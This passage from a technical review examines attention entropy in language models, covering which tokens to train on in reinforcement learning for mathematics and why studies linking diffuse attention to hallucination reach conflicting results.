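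### Training on sharp or diffuse tokens

Attention entropy also varies from token to token within one answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tested whether the tokens with the sharpest attention are the most useful to learn from. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that reached the right answer. Each version of the training updated the model on a different selection of tokens from these solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and the average across four benchmarks including AIME.

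| Tokens used | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 33.7 |
| 20% with the lowest entropy | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| 20% with the highest entropy, all runs | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| 20% with the highest entropy, runs that did not collapse | 12.3 | 35.8 |
| All, weighted by entropy | 7.4 | 37.4 |

Training on the tokens with the sharpest (lowest-entropy) attention was stable but gave slightly worse results than training on random tokens. Training on those with the most diffuse (highest-entropy) attention collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three did unusually well on AIME, though looking only at the successful runs exaggerates how useful those tokens are. The best average came from using all tokens but emphasising low-entropy ones early in training and high-entropy ones later. So tokens with diffuse attention seem to help the model learn, provided that other tokens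 keep the training stable.

The study also found that attention entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty about the next token. The correlation between the two was −0.19 across 97,995 tokens. Diffuse attention therefore does not generally indicate an uncertain prediction, although van Dijk treats evenly spread attention as a state of maximum uncertainty.

A token can have low attention entropy because it draws on a few relevant facts or because it attends mostly to a sink. By some measures, low-entropy tokens attended slightly further back in the text than others, which *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* attributes to selective retrieval. A sink at the start of the text would also increase this distance.

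### Why the measurements disagree

The results conflict most clearly for two models that appear in more than one study. Jalilifard and colleagues found their strongest link between diffuse attention and hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly any link in Qwen3-32B. Ostmeier and colleagues' untrained average was near chance for Llama-3.1-8B and reached 0.800 for Qwen3-32B. The two studies used mostly different questions and labelled answers differently, one by GPT-4's judgement and the other mainly by exact match with a reference answer. They also computed entropy differently, which alone can reverse a comparison.

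Context length is one reason. The table shows three common measures for a head that attends equally to four tokens and for one that attends equally to every token in the text.

| Attention pattern | Tokens available (T) | H | H / ln T | ln T − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 4 tokens | 100 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 3.22 |
| Even over 4 tokens | 1,000 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 5.52 |
| Even over all tokens | 100 | 4.61 | 1 | 0 |
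| Even over all tokens | 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 | 0 |

In the longer text, plain entropy stays the same for the head that always picks four tokens, but the two adjusted measures make its attention look sharper. For the head that attends evenly to everything, the adjusted measures stay the same and plain entropy makes its attention look more diffuse. Real models contain both kinds of head, so no single adjustment removes the effect of length from all of them. If wrong answers tend to follow longer prompts or longer reasoning, the attention behind them can look diffuse when measured by plain entropy and sharp when measured by van Dijk's divergence. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, van Dijk found that neither prompt length nor answer length predicted correctness well, so length is unlikely to explain that result.

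Sinks can also make attention in wrong answers look either more diffuse or sharper. All four studies that compare right and wrong answers include the first token when they compute entropy, and where a head has a strong sink, the entropy mostly depends on how much weight the sink receives. More diffuse attention in a hallucinated answer may mean that heads spread their attention over more of the text, or only that they put less weight on the sink. Sharper attention may mean that heads concentrated on a misleading word, or that nothing in the text was relevant to them and they contributed almost nothing to the output. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot distinguish sinks from a real failure to share context.

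The choice of tokens and the averaging method also matter. Aiersilan uses only the last token of each answer, while HeadEntropy averages over all the answer's tokens. Both compute each head's entropy before averaging, whereas *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the heads' attention weights first, which can make a layer look more diffuse than its individual heads are.

There is no agreement on which layers or heads to use. Aiersilan's best results came from the first layer on HaluEval-QA but from the middle or last layer on every other dataset. Van Dijk found the largest differences in the middle layers, but no single head was useful on all four datasets. Removing the 50 most influential heads from the predictor raised its AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872, which means many of the remaining heads contain much the same information.
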